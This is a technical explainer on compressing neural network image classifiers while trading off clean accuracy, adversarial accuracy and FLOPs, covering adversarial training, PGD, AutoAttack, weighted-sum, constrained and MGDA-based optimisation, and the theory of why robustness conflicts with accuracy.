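# Trade-offs among clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and computational cost in compressed neural networks

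## The three objectives and the main ways to compress a network

Neural network compression turns a trained network into one that is smaller or needs less computation but does the same job almost as well. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which combines its input numbers using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a score that is high when the network's answers are wrong. The most accurate networks tend to be large, but phones, drones and cars have limited memory and power and little time to compute each answer.

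Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Someone who compresses a classifier wants it to keep labelling ordinary pictures correctly (high clean accuracy) while using few floating-point operations (FLOPs) per picture. Where people might tamper with the pictures, as with face recognition or a car that reads road signs, it should also label altered pictures correctly (high adversarial accuracy). Improving one of these three objectives usually makes another worse.

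### Adversarial examples and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a trained model misclassifies it. The change to an image may be too small for a person to see, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give an exact version. Take a classifier $g$ that computes a score $g_k$ for each class $k$ and answers with the highest-scoring class, and take an input $x$ that it correctly assigns to class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

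$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains all valid inputs, which for images means that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The function $d$ measures how far apart the two inputs are, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest distance the attacker is allowed.

The usual choice for $d$ is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 steps. The l2 norm, the other common choice, measures the overall length of the change, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few pixels. Adversarial accuracy means little without its budget, because a large enough budget defeats every classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning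 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

Adversarial accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the loss. Real attackers often know much less and can only send inputs and read the outputs (a black-box attack). Researchers still use white-box attacks because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, these test how well a system withstands a worst-case adversary.

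Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy, which many papers call "robust accuracy", is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. An input that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure in both, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, but it can be far lower. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that reached 99.2% clean accuracy. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 (on the scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

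### Adversarial training, PGD and AutoAttack

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an attack has already altered. In the notation of Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of methods that compress networks while trying to keep their resistance to attack, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i).$$

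Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x_i$ is a training input with correct label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the change made to that input, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker holds the weights fixed and finds the change within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered inputs.

In practice the two halves alternate. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs an attack, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered pictures. Changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst, but Danskin's theorem guarantees that the step still lowers the outer loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on altered inputs fall steadily.

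Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual attack for the inner half. Its update rule under the l-infinity norm is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the original. The attack repeats these two operations, often starting from a random point inside the budget. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. Each weight update therefore required seven gradient computations for the attack and one more for the weights. The resulting network had 87.3% clean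 accuracy, and its adversarial accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

As those last two figures suggest, the measured adversarial accuracy depends on the attack, and a weak attack flatters the model. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on settings the tester happens to choose. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of PGD that halve their own step size when the loss stops improving, one using the ordinary cross-entropy training loss and the other a loss that stays the same if someone rescales the network's scores;
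- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per input.

An input counts towards adversarial accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in the ensemble. Croce and Hein proposed the ensemble as a minimal test for any new defence, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

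### Counting FLOPs

Most of the computation in an image classifier happens in convolutions. A convolutional layer receives a stack of grids called channels (a colour photograph has three: red, green and blue) and slides a set of small filters over them. Each filter spans all the input channels and produces one output channel. To compute a single output value, the filter multiplies each input value under it by a weight and adds up the products. With $C_{in}$ input channels and a $K \times K$ filter, that takes $C_{in}K^2$ multiplications. The layer does this for every position in the output and for every filter, so the count is

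$$H_{out} \times W_{out} \times C_{in} \times C_{out} \times K^2,$$

that is, output height times output width times input channels times output channels times kernel area. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, use the same count. Its unit is the multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), one multiplication together with the addition that follows it.

A layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 32×32 output map needs 32 × 32 × 64 × 64 × 9 = 37,748,736 MACs. Halving both channel counts reduces this to 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,437,184, a quarter of the original. Halving only the output channels would reduce it by half.

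Some papers count a MAC as one floating-point operation and others as two. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, a review of 81 papers, observe that authors often use "FLOPs" for the number of multiply-adds, and *SPRUNN* (2026), a pruning paper, counts this way. *Pagoda* (2025) instead counts $C_{in}K^2$ multiplications and $C_{in}K^2 - 1$ additions for each output value, or about two operations per weight. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) and *AutoPruner* (2018) use $2HW(C_{in}K^2+1)C_{out}$, where the extra 1 accounts for the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each output value. By that formula the example layer requires 75,628,544 FLOPs. Percentage savings are nearly the same under either convention, but absolute figures from two papers may differ by a factor of two for the same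 network.

FLOPs also differ from size, because a convolution uses each weight at every position of the map, while a fully connected layer, where every input feeds every output, uses each weight only once per picture. Li and colleagues give the example of VGG-16, an older and very large classifier. Its fully connected layers hold 90% of the weights but account for less than 1% of the operations, so deleting most of the network's weights could barely change its FLOPs. Some newer designs reduce FLOPs directly by splitting a convolution in two: one 3×3 filter for each input channel, then 1×1 filters that mix the channels. For the example layer, this takes 589,824 + 4,194,304 = 4,784,128 MACs, about an eighth of the original.

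### Four ways to make a network cheaper

**Pruning** removes weights. Given a target sparsity, the share of weights to remove, it looks for the remaining set with the lowest loss. Trying every set is infeasible, so most methods follow a routine that Blalock and colleagues describe: train the network, score each weight (often by its absolute value), delete the lowest-scoring ones, and train a little more to recover accuracy. Many methods repeat the last two steps several times.

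Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. According to Piras and colleagues, it usually keeps more accuracy than structured pruning at the same sparsity because it is less restricted in which weights it can delete. It mainly saves storage. The remaining weights are scattered through memory, and Zhou and Shen (2026) report in *Prune-Quantize-Distill* that on standard processors the pruned network often runs no faster and sometimes runs slightly slower.

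Structured pruning deletes whole filters or channels, leaving a smaller standard network that needs fewer FLOPs and runs faster on ordinary hardware. It also reduces computation in the next layer, which no longer needs the weights applied to the deleted channel. Removing one of the 64 filters in the example layer saves 589,824 MACs there and the same number in the next layer if it has the same shape. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues removed 64% of the weights and 34% of the operations of a VGG-16 variant in this way. After retraining, its error on unaltered images was 6.60%, compared with 6.75% before pruning.

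**Quantisation** stores a network's numbers with fewer bits than the usual 32-bit floating-point format. An 8-bit version divides each value $x$ by a scale factor, rounds the result, and adds an offset to get a whole number between 0 and 255. The rounding adds noise, which may lower accuracy. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts storage by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The number of MACs stays the same, but each one takes less computation, so a FLOPs count misses the gain. Some papers therefore count bit operations, which take the precision of the numbers into account.

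**Distillation** trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger, better network, the teacher. It recovers accuracy that a small network would otherwise lose, so designers can use a smaller one, but it saves no storage or time by itself. Zhou and Shen apply it last, after pruning and 8-bit quantisation. In the version for attacked inputs, the student learns to match the teacher's output for the clean image even when its own input is the altered image.

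**Cutting smaller networks out of a larger one** avoids a separate training run for every device. The designer trains one large network, the supernet, so that many smaller networks inside it, called subnets, work using its weights. A subnet needs fewer FLOPs than the supernet because it is narrower or shallower. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) builds a supernet with five stages. Each stage can have two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three possible expansions (the number of channels in its middle part). That gives $(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$ subnets.

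These methods can be combined. Deleting half the weights of a 32-bit network and storing the rest in 8 bits shrinks it to about an eighth of its size, ignoring the space needed to record which weights remain. A compression configuration defines one compressed model by listing the channels, sparsity or bit-width for each layer. A network of ordinary depth has far too many configurations to train each one and test it against attacks.

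Blalock and colleagues argue that, even when only accuracy and efficiency matter, a family of models at different points of the trade-off describes a pruning method better than a single compressed model does. Adversarial accuracy makes the choice of model harder, because a model can do very well on the other two quantities and still fail under attack. *ORBITAL* (2026), a method for compressing networks in brain–computer interfaces, measures savings by the number of weights removed. It selects the smallest network whose clean and adversarial accuracy stay within set margins of the original's. It also keeps every candidate that no other candidate dominates, meaning that no other is at least as good on clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and weights removed, and better on at least one of them.

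## Stating three objectives as one optimisation problem

Compressing a network involves two choices: the compression configuration $c$ and the weights $\theta$ that the smaller network uses. Let clean error be one minus clean accuracy, and adversarial error one minus adversarial accuracy at a stated perturbation budget. The whole task is then

$$\min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; F(c) = \big(E_{clean}(\theta^*(c), c),\; E_{adv}(\theta^*(c), c),\; \mathrm{FLOPs}(c)\big)$$

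$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(c) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{train}(\theta, c).$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every allowed configuration. The second line is the inner problem, which is to train weights for one configuration. The first line is the outer problem, which is to compare the trained configurations on three numbers, measured on data not used for training. *SiamNAS* (2025), a method for searching over network designs, has the same nested structure, but its three objectives are error, number of weights and FLOPs, and do not include adversarial error.

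The three objectives take very different amounts of computation to evaluate. FLOPs depend only on the configuration, so a program can compute them before any training. Measuring clean and adversarial error requires trained weights, and adversarial error also requires an attack on every test input.

The inner problem also minimises a single loss, and the choice of loss determines part of the trade-off. Ordinary training leaves adversarial accuracy close to zero for almost any configuration, while adversarial training raises it but usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. Some losses have a setting that balances clean error against adversarial error. Changing this setting changes $\theta^*(c)$, and therefore both accuracy objectives, so $c$ should include it.

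### Dominance and the Pareto front

A vector of three numbers usually has no single smallest value, because one model may have the lowest clean error and another the fewest FLOPs. Dominance is the part of the comparison that needs no opinion about how many FLOPs a point of accuracy is worth. Model $a$ dominates model $b$ if

$$F_i(a) \le F_i(b) \text{ for every objective } i, \qquad F_j(a) < F_j(b) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

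Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, define the efficient set as the configurations that no other configuration dominates, and the Pareto front as the objective vectors of those configurations. Two quite different networks in the efficient set can share one point on the Pareto front.

Many models often remain undominated, as with the brain-recording classifiers in *ORBITAL*. The table names each narrower network after the share of its width that the method aimed to remove. Each of these networks had a round of adversarial training after pruning. The adversarial figures are for four attacks combined.

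| Network | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | MACs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | 57.39% | 21.27% | 0% |
| S10 | 55.32% | 22.22% | 12.56% |
| S25 | 53.95% | 23.06% | 25.10% |
| S40 | 52.34% | 20.69% | 37.63% |
| S50 | 49.83% | 19.70% | 50.14% |
| S60 | 44.68% | 18.38% | 62.63% |

Each model in the table needs less computation than the one above it but has lower clean accuracy, so none of the six dominates another. If computation were not an objective, S25 would dominate S40, S50 and S60, because it has higher clean and adversarial accuracy than all three. Adding an objective can therefore increase the number of non-dominated models.

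Dominance also treats every difference as real, however small. S25's adversarial accuracy is 1.79 points higher than the full network's, but a test across the nine people whose recordings make up the data gave $p = 0.57$, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A search can compare only the models it has tried. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) points out that a model that is Pareto-optimal among the candidates may still be dominated by one that nobody trained. The search therefore returns an approximation of the front. If the measurements are right, this approximation is never better than the true front, but it may be worse.

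Emmerich and Deutz distinguish methods by when the designer states a preference. In an a priori method, the designer states it first, for example as weights on the objectives, and the optimiser returns one model. In an a posteriori method, such as an evolutionary search that keeps an archive, the optimiser looks for the whole undominated set and the designer chooses afterwards. The formulations below all replace the vector problem with one that an ordinary single-objective optimiser or gradient descent can handle, but a run normally ends with one model.

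### A weighted sum and what it cannot find

The simplest scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

$$\min_{c} \; w_1 E_{clean} + w_2 E_{adv} + w_3\, \mathrm{FLOPs}.$$

If all three weights are positive, no model can dominate the one with the lowest weighted sum, because a dominating model would be at least as good in every term and better in at least one, and so would have a lower sum. However, some undominated models do not have the lowest sum under any choice of weights.

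Take an invented example of three models with equal FLOPs. Model A has 86% clean and 40% adversarial accuracy, model B has 80% and 50%, and model C has 82.5% and 44%. C has more adversarial accuracy than A and more clean accuracy than B, so neither dominates it. Now give clean accuracy the weight $w$ and adversarial accuracy the weight $1-w$. The scores are

$$S_A = 40 + 46w, \qquad S_B = 50 + 30w, \qquad S_C = 44 + 38.5w.$$

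C beats A only if $w$ is below 0.533 and beats B only if $w$ is above 0.706, so C does not beat both at any weight. C comes closest at $w = 0.625$, where A and B tie at 68.75 and C scores 68.06.

A graph of clean accuracy against adversarial accuracy shows why. At 82.5% clean accuracy, the straight line from A to B is at 45.8% adversarial accuracy, and C lies below it at 44%. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler towards the top right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches only the last remaining point. At any angle, the ruler passes C before it has passed both A and B. Trying more weights therefore does not help, because the search jumps from A to B. A front with a dent like the one at C is called non-convex.

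Units are a more common problem. A weight that suits FLOPs counted in millions is wrong by a factor of a thousand for FLOPs counted in billions, and the objectives have no natural common scale. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (Varam and AlHajri, 2026) lists both the dents in the front and the fragile search for weights as problems. It also cites a 2022 result by Xin and colleagues that a well-tuned weighted sum often does as well as more elaborate methods, so the dents may matter less in practice than the geometry suggests. How much they matter depends on the shape of the front, which nobody knows before the search.

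### Constraints

The alternative is to keep one objective and turn the others into limits:

$$\min_{c} \; E_{clean} \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{adv} \le b_1, \quad \mathrm{FLOPs} \le b_2.$$

The constrained problem finds the model that the weighted sum missed. In the invented example, requiring at least 43% adversarial accuracy rules out A, and C has the higher clean accuracy of the remaining two. If the limits are set to the adversarial accuracy and cost of an undominated model, no other model within them can have lower clean error, because it would dominate that model. Every point on the front is therefore the answer to some constrained problem. When two models within the limits have equal clean error, the optimiser may return the one with lower adversarial accuracy.

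Constraints also suit the way engineers receive their requirements. A chip that has to process thirty pictures a second gives a FLOPs budget more or less directly, whereas nobody is given a weight for FLOPs. The drawback is that a limit excludes a network that misses it only slightly, however well the network does on the other objectives. *ORBITAL* allows a network to fall three points below the full network in clean accuracy and two in adversarial accuracy, and the smallest network within those margins is S10. S25 saves twice as much computation as S10 and has the highest adversarial accuracy in the table, but its clean accuracy is 3.44 points below the full network's. It would have met the clean-accuracy limit if the margin had been three and a half points.

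If the designer limits only FLOPs, clean and adversarial accuracy remain as two objectives that still have to be balanced. Mousavi and colleagues fix a FLOPs limit and pass predictions of both accuracies to an evolutionary search. Merging the inner and outer problems takes less computation. One of the methods tested in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019) runs adversarial training with a cap on the number of non-zero weights, so a single training run chooses both which weights to keep and their values.

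A plain constrained optimisation run gives one model for one set of limits. Tracing the trade-off surface across all three objectives therefore takes a grid of runs. For example, combining ten FLOPs budgets with ten minimum levels of adversarial accuracy takes a hundred runs.

Some methods combine a weighted sum with constraints. Baghdadi, Belhamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Compression (HiReLC)*, choose a configuration by maximising

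$$\mathcal{F}(c) = \alpha\,\mathcal{A}(c) + \beta\,\mathcal{R}(c) - \gamma\,\mathcal{V}(c),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is clean accuracy after compression and $\mathcal{R}$ is the compression ratio, the original storage divided by what remains. $\mathcal{V}$ penalises an unstable search. Two constraints cap the loss of accuracy and set a minimum ratio. For each filter group the method picks a bit-width, the share of channels to keep, a number format (two options) and a rounding scheme (four options). The last two choices alone give $8^{50}$, or about $10^{45}$, configurations for a network with fifty groups.

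The search therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. One set of agents divides the storage budget among the blocks of the network, and another sets the details of each block. Baghdadi and colleagues report ratios between 5.99 and 6.72, measured in storage rather than FLOPs, with accuracy losses from 0.55% to 5.62% in most settings and a gain of 3.83% in one. HiReLC returns one configuration per run and does not optimise adversarial accuracy, which appears in neither the score nor the constraints.

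### A shaped reward

A reinforcement-learning agent needs only a number at the end of each attempt, so the objectives can enter through any formula, including one that multiplies them. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, start from a large teacher network. The agent decides how much of the depth and width to keep in each stage of the network. The resulting sub-network then goes through adversarial training and faces an attack on 256 held-out images. If it stays within the FLOPs budget, the reward is

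$$r = C(2 - C) \cdot \frac{A_{student}}{A_{teacher}},$$

where the fraction is the sub-network's adversarial accuracy relative to the teacher's and $C$ is the compression ratio.

Here $C$ must mean the share of the teacher that the agent removes, because Wang and colleagues say that the curve encourages higher compression and peaks at $C = 1$. (A figure in the same paper uses $C$ for the share that remains, but the formula would then reward leaving the teacher uncompressed.) Since $C(2-C) = 1 - (1-C)^2$, the curve is an upside-down parabola that rises from 0 at $C = 0$ to 1 at $C = 1$, and its slope, $2 - 2C$, shrinks steadily to zero. The curve rises by 0.75 as $C$ goes from 0 to 0.5, but by only 0.25 as $C$ goes from 0.5 to 1.

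The flattening limits how much adversarial accuracy the agent will give up for a smaller network. Going from 50% to 60% removed raises the factor from 0.75 to 0.84, so the reward increases even if adversarial accuracy falls by a tenth. Going from 80% to 90% raises the factor from 0.96 to 0.99, and a fall of just over 3% cancels the gain. HiReLC's ratio grows faster as more is removed, from 2 to 2.5 over the first step and from 5 to 10 over the second, so it increasingly rewards extreme compression.

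If the sub-network exceeds the FLOPs budget, the reward becomes $\varepsilon(r + 1) - 1$, with $r$ as before and $\varepsilon$ falling from 1 to 0 during training. At the start the reward equals $r$, so the agent can explore large sub-networks without a penalty. By the end every sub-network over budget gets a reward of −1.

Clean accuracy does not appear in the reward and matters only because adversarial accuracy cannot exceed it. More generally, *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026) argues that a reward function that fully reflects all objectives is very hard to define. A product also leaves the rate of exchange between objectives implicit, whereas a weighted sum makes it explicit.

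On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 5 billion FLOPs, Wang and colleagues report that their sub-network reaches 86.32% clean accuracy and 57.66% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.62% and 51.66% for the teacher. The sub-network's adversarial accuracy may be overstated because, by their description, they generated the adversarial images by attacking the teacher, which usually gives a weaker attack than targeting the network under test. Their PGD results also look like the product of a weak attack, because doubling the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers the sub-network's accuracy only from 60.48% to 60.15%.

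Each run gives one sub-network for one budget, but the agent is reusable. After about 45 hours of general training on varied teachers, datasets and attacks, adapting it to a new setting takes three to ten hours.

### A descent direction common to all objectives

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, needs no fixed weights. At every step it searches for a direction that improves all the objectives at once.

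Take two losses with gradients $u_1$ and $u_2$. A small step along a direction $d$ changes loss $i$ by an amount proportional to $u_i \cdot d$, so a useful direction makes both products negative. MGDA makes the worse of the two as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps $d$ from growing without limit. *Many-Objective Multi-Solution Transport* (2024) gives the problem in this form:

$$\min_{d} \; \Big\{ \max(u_1 \cdot d,\; u_2 \cdot d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2 \Big\}.$$

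The larger of two numbers is also the largest weighted average of them, so the maximum over the two losses can become a maximum over a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Write $g = \gamma u_1 + (1-\gamma) u_2$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the direction that minimises $g \cdot d + \frac{1}{2}\|d\|^2$ is $d = -g$, and the minimum is $-\frac{1}{2}\|g\|^2$. Maximising that over $\gamma$ means making $g$ as short as possible:

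$$\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \|\gamma u_1 + (1-\gamma) u_2\|^2.$$

This is a quadratic in one variable. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{(u_2 - u_1) \cdot u_2}{\|u_1 - u_2\|^2},$$

with any value below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer end. When $\hat{\gamma}$ lies strictly between the ends, $g$ is perpendicular to $u_1 - u_2$. It follows that $g \cdot u_1 = g \cdot u_2 = \|g\|^2$, so both losses fall at the same rate.

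Suppose two losses have partly opposing gradients, $u_1 = (9, 0)$ and $u_2 = (-3, 4)$. Their equally weighted average is $(3, 2)$, whose dot product is 27 with $u_1$ and −1 with $u_2$, so a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. MGDA instead gives $u_1$ a weight of $\hat{\gamma} = 52/160 = 0.325$, which yields $g = (0.9, 2.7)$. The dot product of $g$ with each gradient is 8.1, so a small step against $g$ lowers both losses.

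MGDA stops when the shortest combination of the gradients has length zero, which for two non-zero gradients means that they point in opposite directions. Such a point is Pareto-stationary, meaning that no small step improves both losses. It need not be on the Pareto front, just as a flat spot on a bumpy surface need not be the lowest point. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that for neural networks these algorithms are guaranteed to reach only Pareto-stationary points. Each run also gives only one model, and the designer cannot choose where the algorithm stops. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), MGDA can end anywhere on the Pareto set and often learns much more slowly than other methods.

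*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) made MGDA practical for deep networks with more than two objectives, where the shortest combination of gradients has no such simple formula. Two methods have since used the two-objective version to search for network designs that resist attack. Both build on DARTS, a search method in which each connection in the network computes a mixture of candidate operations, such as a 3×3 convolution or a pooling step. Adjustable numbers $\alpha$ set the proportions, so gradient descent can change the design as well as the weights. When the search ends, each connection keeps the operation with the largest share.

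#### E2RNAS

*Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called E2RNAS. Each round first takes an adversarial training step on the weights, using a one-step attack with a budget of 2/255. It then computes the gradients, with respect to $\alpha$, of the clean loss on validation images and of the number of weights in the design. The formula for $\hat{\gamma}$ combines them into one update of $\alpha$. The number of weights is averaged over the mixture, because a count that jumps as one operation overtakes another has no usable gradient. Adversarial accuracy is thus not among the objectives that MGDA balances, and enters only through the weights, in the inner problem.

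Without a floor on size, the search drifted to tiny designs full of operations that have no weights, and clean error rose from 4.19% to 8.30%. Yue and colleagues therefore replace the count with a constant whenever it falls below a minimum. Under MGDA, the constant's zero gradient makes the shortest combination of gradients zero too, so by the formula the design stops changing, even if the clean loss could still fall.

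On CIFAR-10, the E2RNAS design with 2.1 MB of weights had 4.19% clean error and 9.61% adversarial accuracy under PGD at 2/255. A DARTS design of nearly the same size had 2.68% clean error and 5.42% adversarial accuracy. Replacing MGDA with equal weights gave 5.48% and 8.11%, worse on both measures. Leaving adversarial training out of the search gave 2.84% and 8.91% at a similar size, so including it raised adversarial accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points. All these networks fail on about nine attacked images in ten, even though the budget is a quarter of the usual 8/255. The final networks went through ordinary training, so the results are better evidence of the limits of design without adversarial training than of which design is best.

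#### ARNAS

Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, apply MGDA to a different pair of objectives, the clean and adversarial losses on validation images. Earlier searches added the two losses with a fixed coefficient, and Ou and colleagues object that the outcome then depends heavily on its value. Their method, ARNAS, instead recomputes the weight $\hat{\gamma}$ at every step.

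ARNAS still uses a coefficient, multiplying the adversarial loss by 0.1 before applying MGDA, which is sensitive to scale. When $\hat{\gamma}$ lies between its end values, the two scaled losses fall at the same rate, so the original adversarial loss falls ten times as fast as the clean loss. The coefficient therefore gives the adversarial loss more emphasis, whereas in a weighted sum it would give it less.

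After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ARNAS design reached 85.92% clean accuracy and 52.66% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. NADAR, the competing design with the highest adversarial accuracy, reached 86.23% and 50.44%. Part of ARNAS's lead comes from its new set of candidate designs rather than from MGDA, since a search of the same set with a fixed coefficient still reached 85.04% clean accuracy. ARNAS does not include cost as an objective, and its design needs 1.27 billion FLOPs, compared with 700 million for NADAR, with almost the same number of weights. Ou and colleagues suggest that the extra computation contributes to the robustness, so it is hard to attribute the gain to the search method.

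### Putting one objective first

MGDA treats its objectives as equals. In compression they seldom are, since a tiny network that classifies nothing correctly has no use. Varam and AlHajri's method, Priority-Constrained Descent, follows the gradient of the main task and bends away from it only as far as the secondary objective requires. It first rescales both gradients to a length of about one, which removes the problem of units. Call the results $\tilde{g}_1$ for the task and $\tilde{g}_2$ for the secondary objective. The update direction is the vector $d$ closest to $\tilde{g}_1$ that satisfies

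$$\tilde{g}_2 \cdot d \ge \tau \|\tilde{g}_2\|^2.$$

The setting $\tau$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the greatest possible progress on the secondary objective that every step must deliver. (Here the weights move against $d$, as they move against a gradient.) If $\tilde{g}_1$ already meets the condition, the method uses it unchanged. Otherwise

$$d = \tilde{g}_1 + \left(\tau - \frac{\tilde{g}_2 \cdot \tilde{g}_1}{\|\tilde{g}_2\|^2}\right)\tilde{g}_2.$$

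Rescaling the two gradients from the MGDA example gives $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the direction is $(0.58, 0.56)$, which keeps 58% of the progress on the task and achieves 10% on the secondary objective. With $\tau = 1$ the direction is $(0.04, 1.28)$, which keeps only 4% of the progress on the task.

For structured pruning, the task objective is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The secondary objective is Group Lasso, a penalty that pushes whole channels to zero so that the designer can delete them. Adversarial accuracy is not an objective here either. The adversarial loss could in principle replace the task loss, but the theory would not cover its use as the secondary objective, because the analysis assumes that secondary objectives are convex, and a network's loss is not convex in its weights.

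Varam and AlHajri start with a DenseNet-121 that has 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and uses 1.82 billion FLOPs. Setting $\tau$ to 0.01 gave 94.0% accuracy with 5.3 times fewer FLOPs, and setting it to 0.05 gave 89.2% with 45 times fewer. On the harder CIFAR-100, with 90% of the weights removed from a ResNet-34, their method reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for a weighted sum and 1.2% for MGDA, which is about what guessing would give.

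Much of that gap comes from a difference in scale. The penalty's gradient was ten to a hundred times longer than the task's, and the weighted sum in this comparison could only use weights from 0.1 to 0.9, a range too narrow to correct for that difference. Varam and AlHajri report that their method is still more accurate at equal sparsity than methods built for pruning, including a weighted sum tuned over a much wider range, though some of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

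Each run produces one trained network, and applying a stricter threshold can remove more of its channels. Training at different values of $\tau$ gives a curve of clean accuracy against cost, with most of the savings at $\tau \le 0.1$. Varam and AlHajri used 19 values, so one curve took 19 training runs of 300 epochs (passes through the training images), not counting repeats.

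## Why clean and adversarial accuracy conflict

Clean and adversarial accuracy conflict even when the network stays the same size and only its training changes. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the data or current training methods. If the cause is the training, better methods could recover some of the lost accuracy without adding FLOPs.

### A problem where no classifier can have both

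Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which the conflict is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one moderately reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

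With $p = 0.95$, the sign of the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. One weak feature alone has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. The best possible classifier for clean inputs also gives some weight to the first feature and reaches 99.95% accuracy.

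Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice $\eta$ and tiny compared with the noise. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 away from the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier with the best clean accuracy is right about 0.5% of the time under this attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot change the sign of +1 or −1.

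Every other classifier faces the same conflict. When the attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose first feature is right, the result looks exactly like an ordinary input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Let $a$ be the share of such inputs on which it follows the first feature. Ordinary inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data, so following that feature lowers clean accuracy by $0.05a$. Inputs with a right first feature make up the other 95%, so following it raises adversarial accuracy by $0.95a$.

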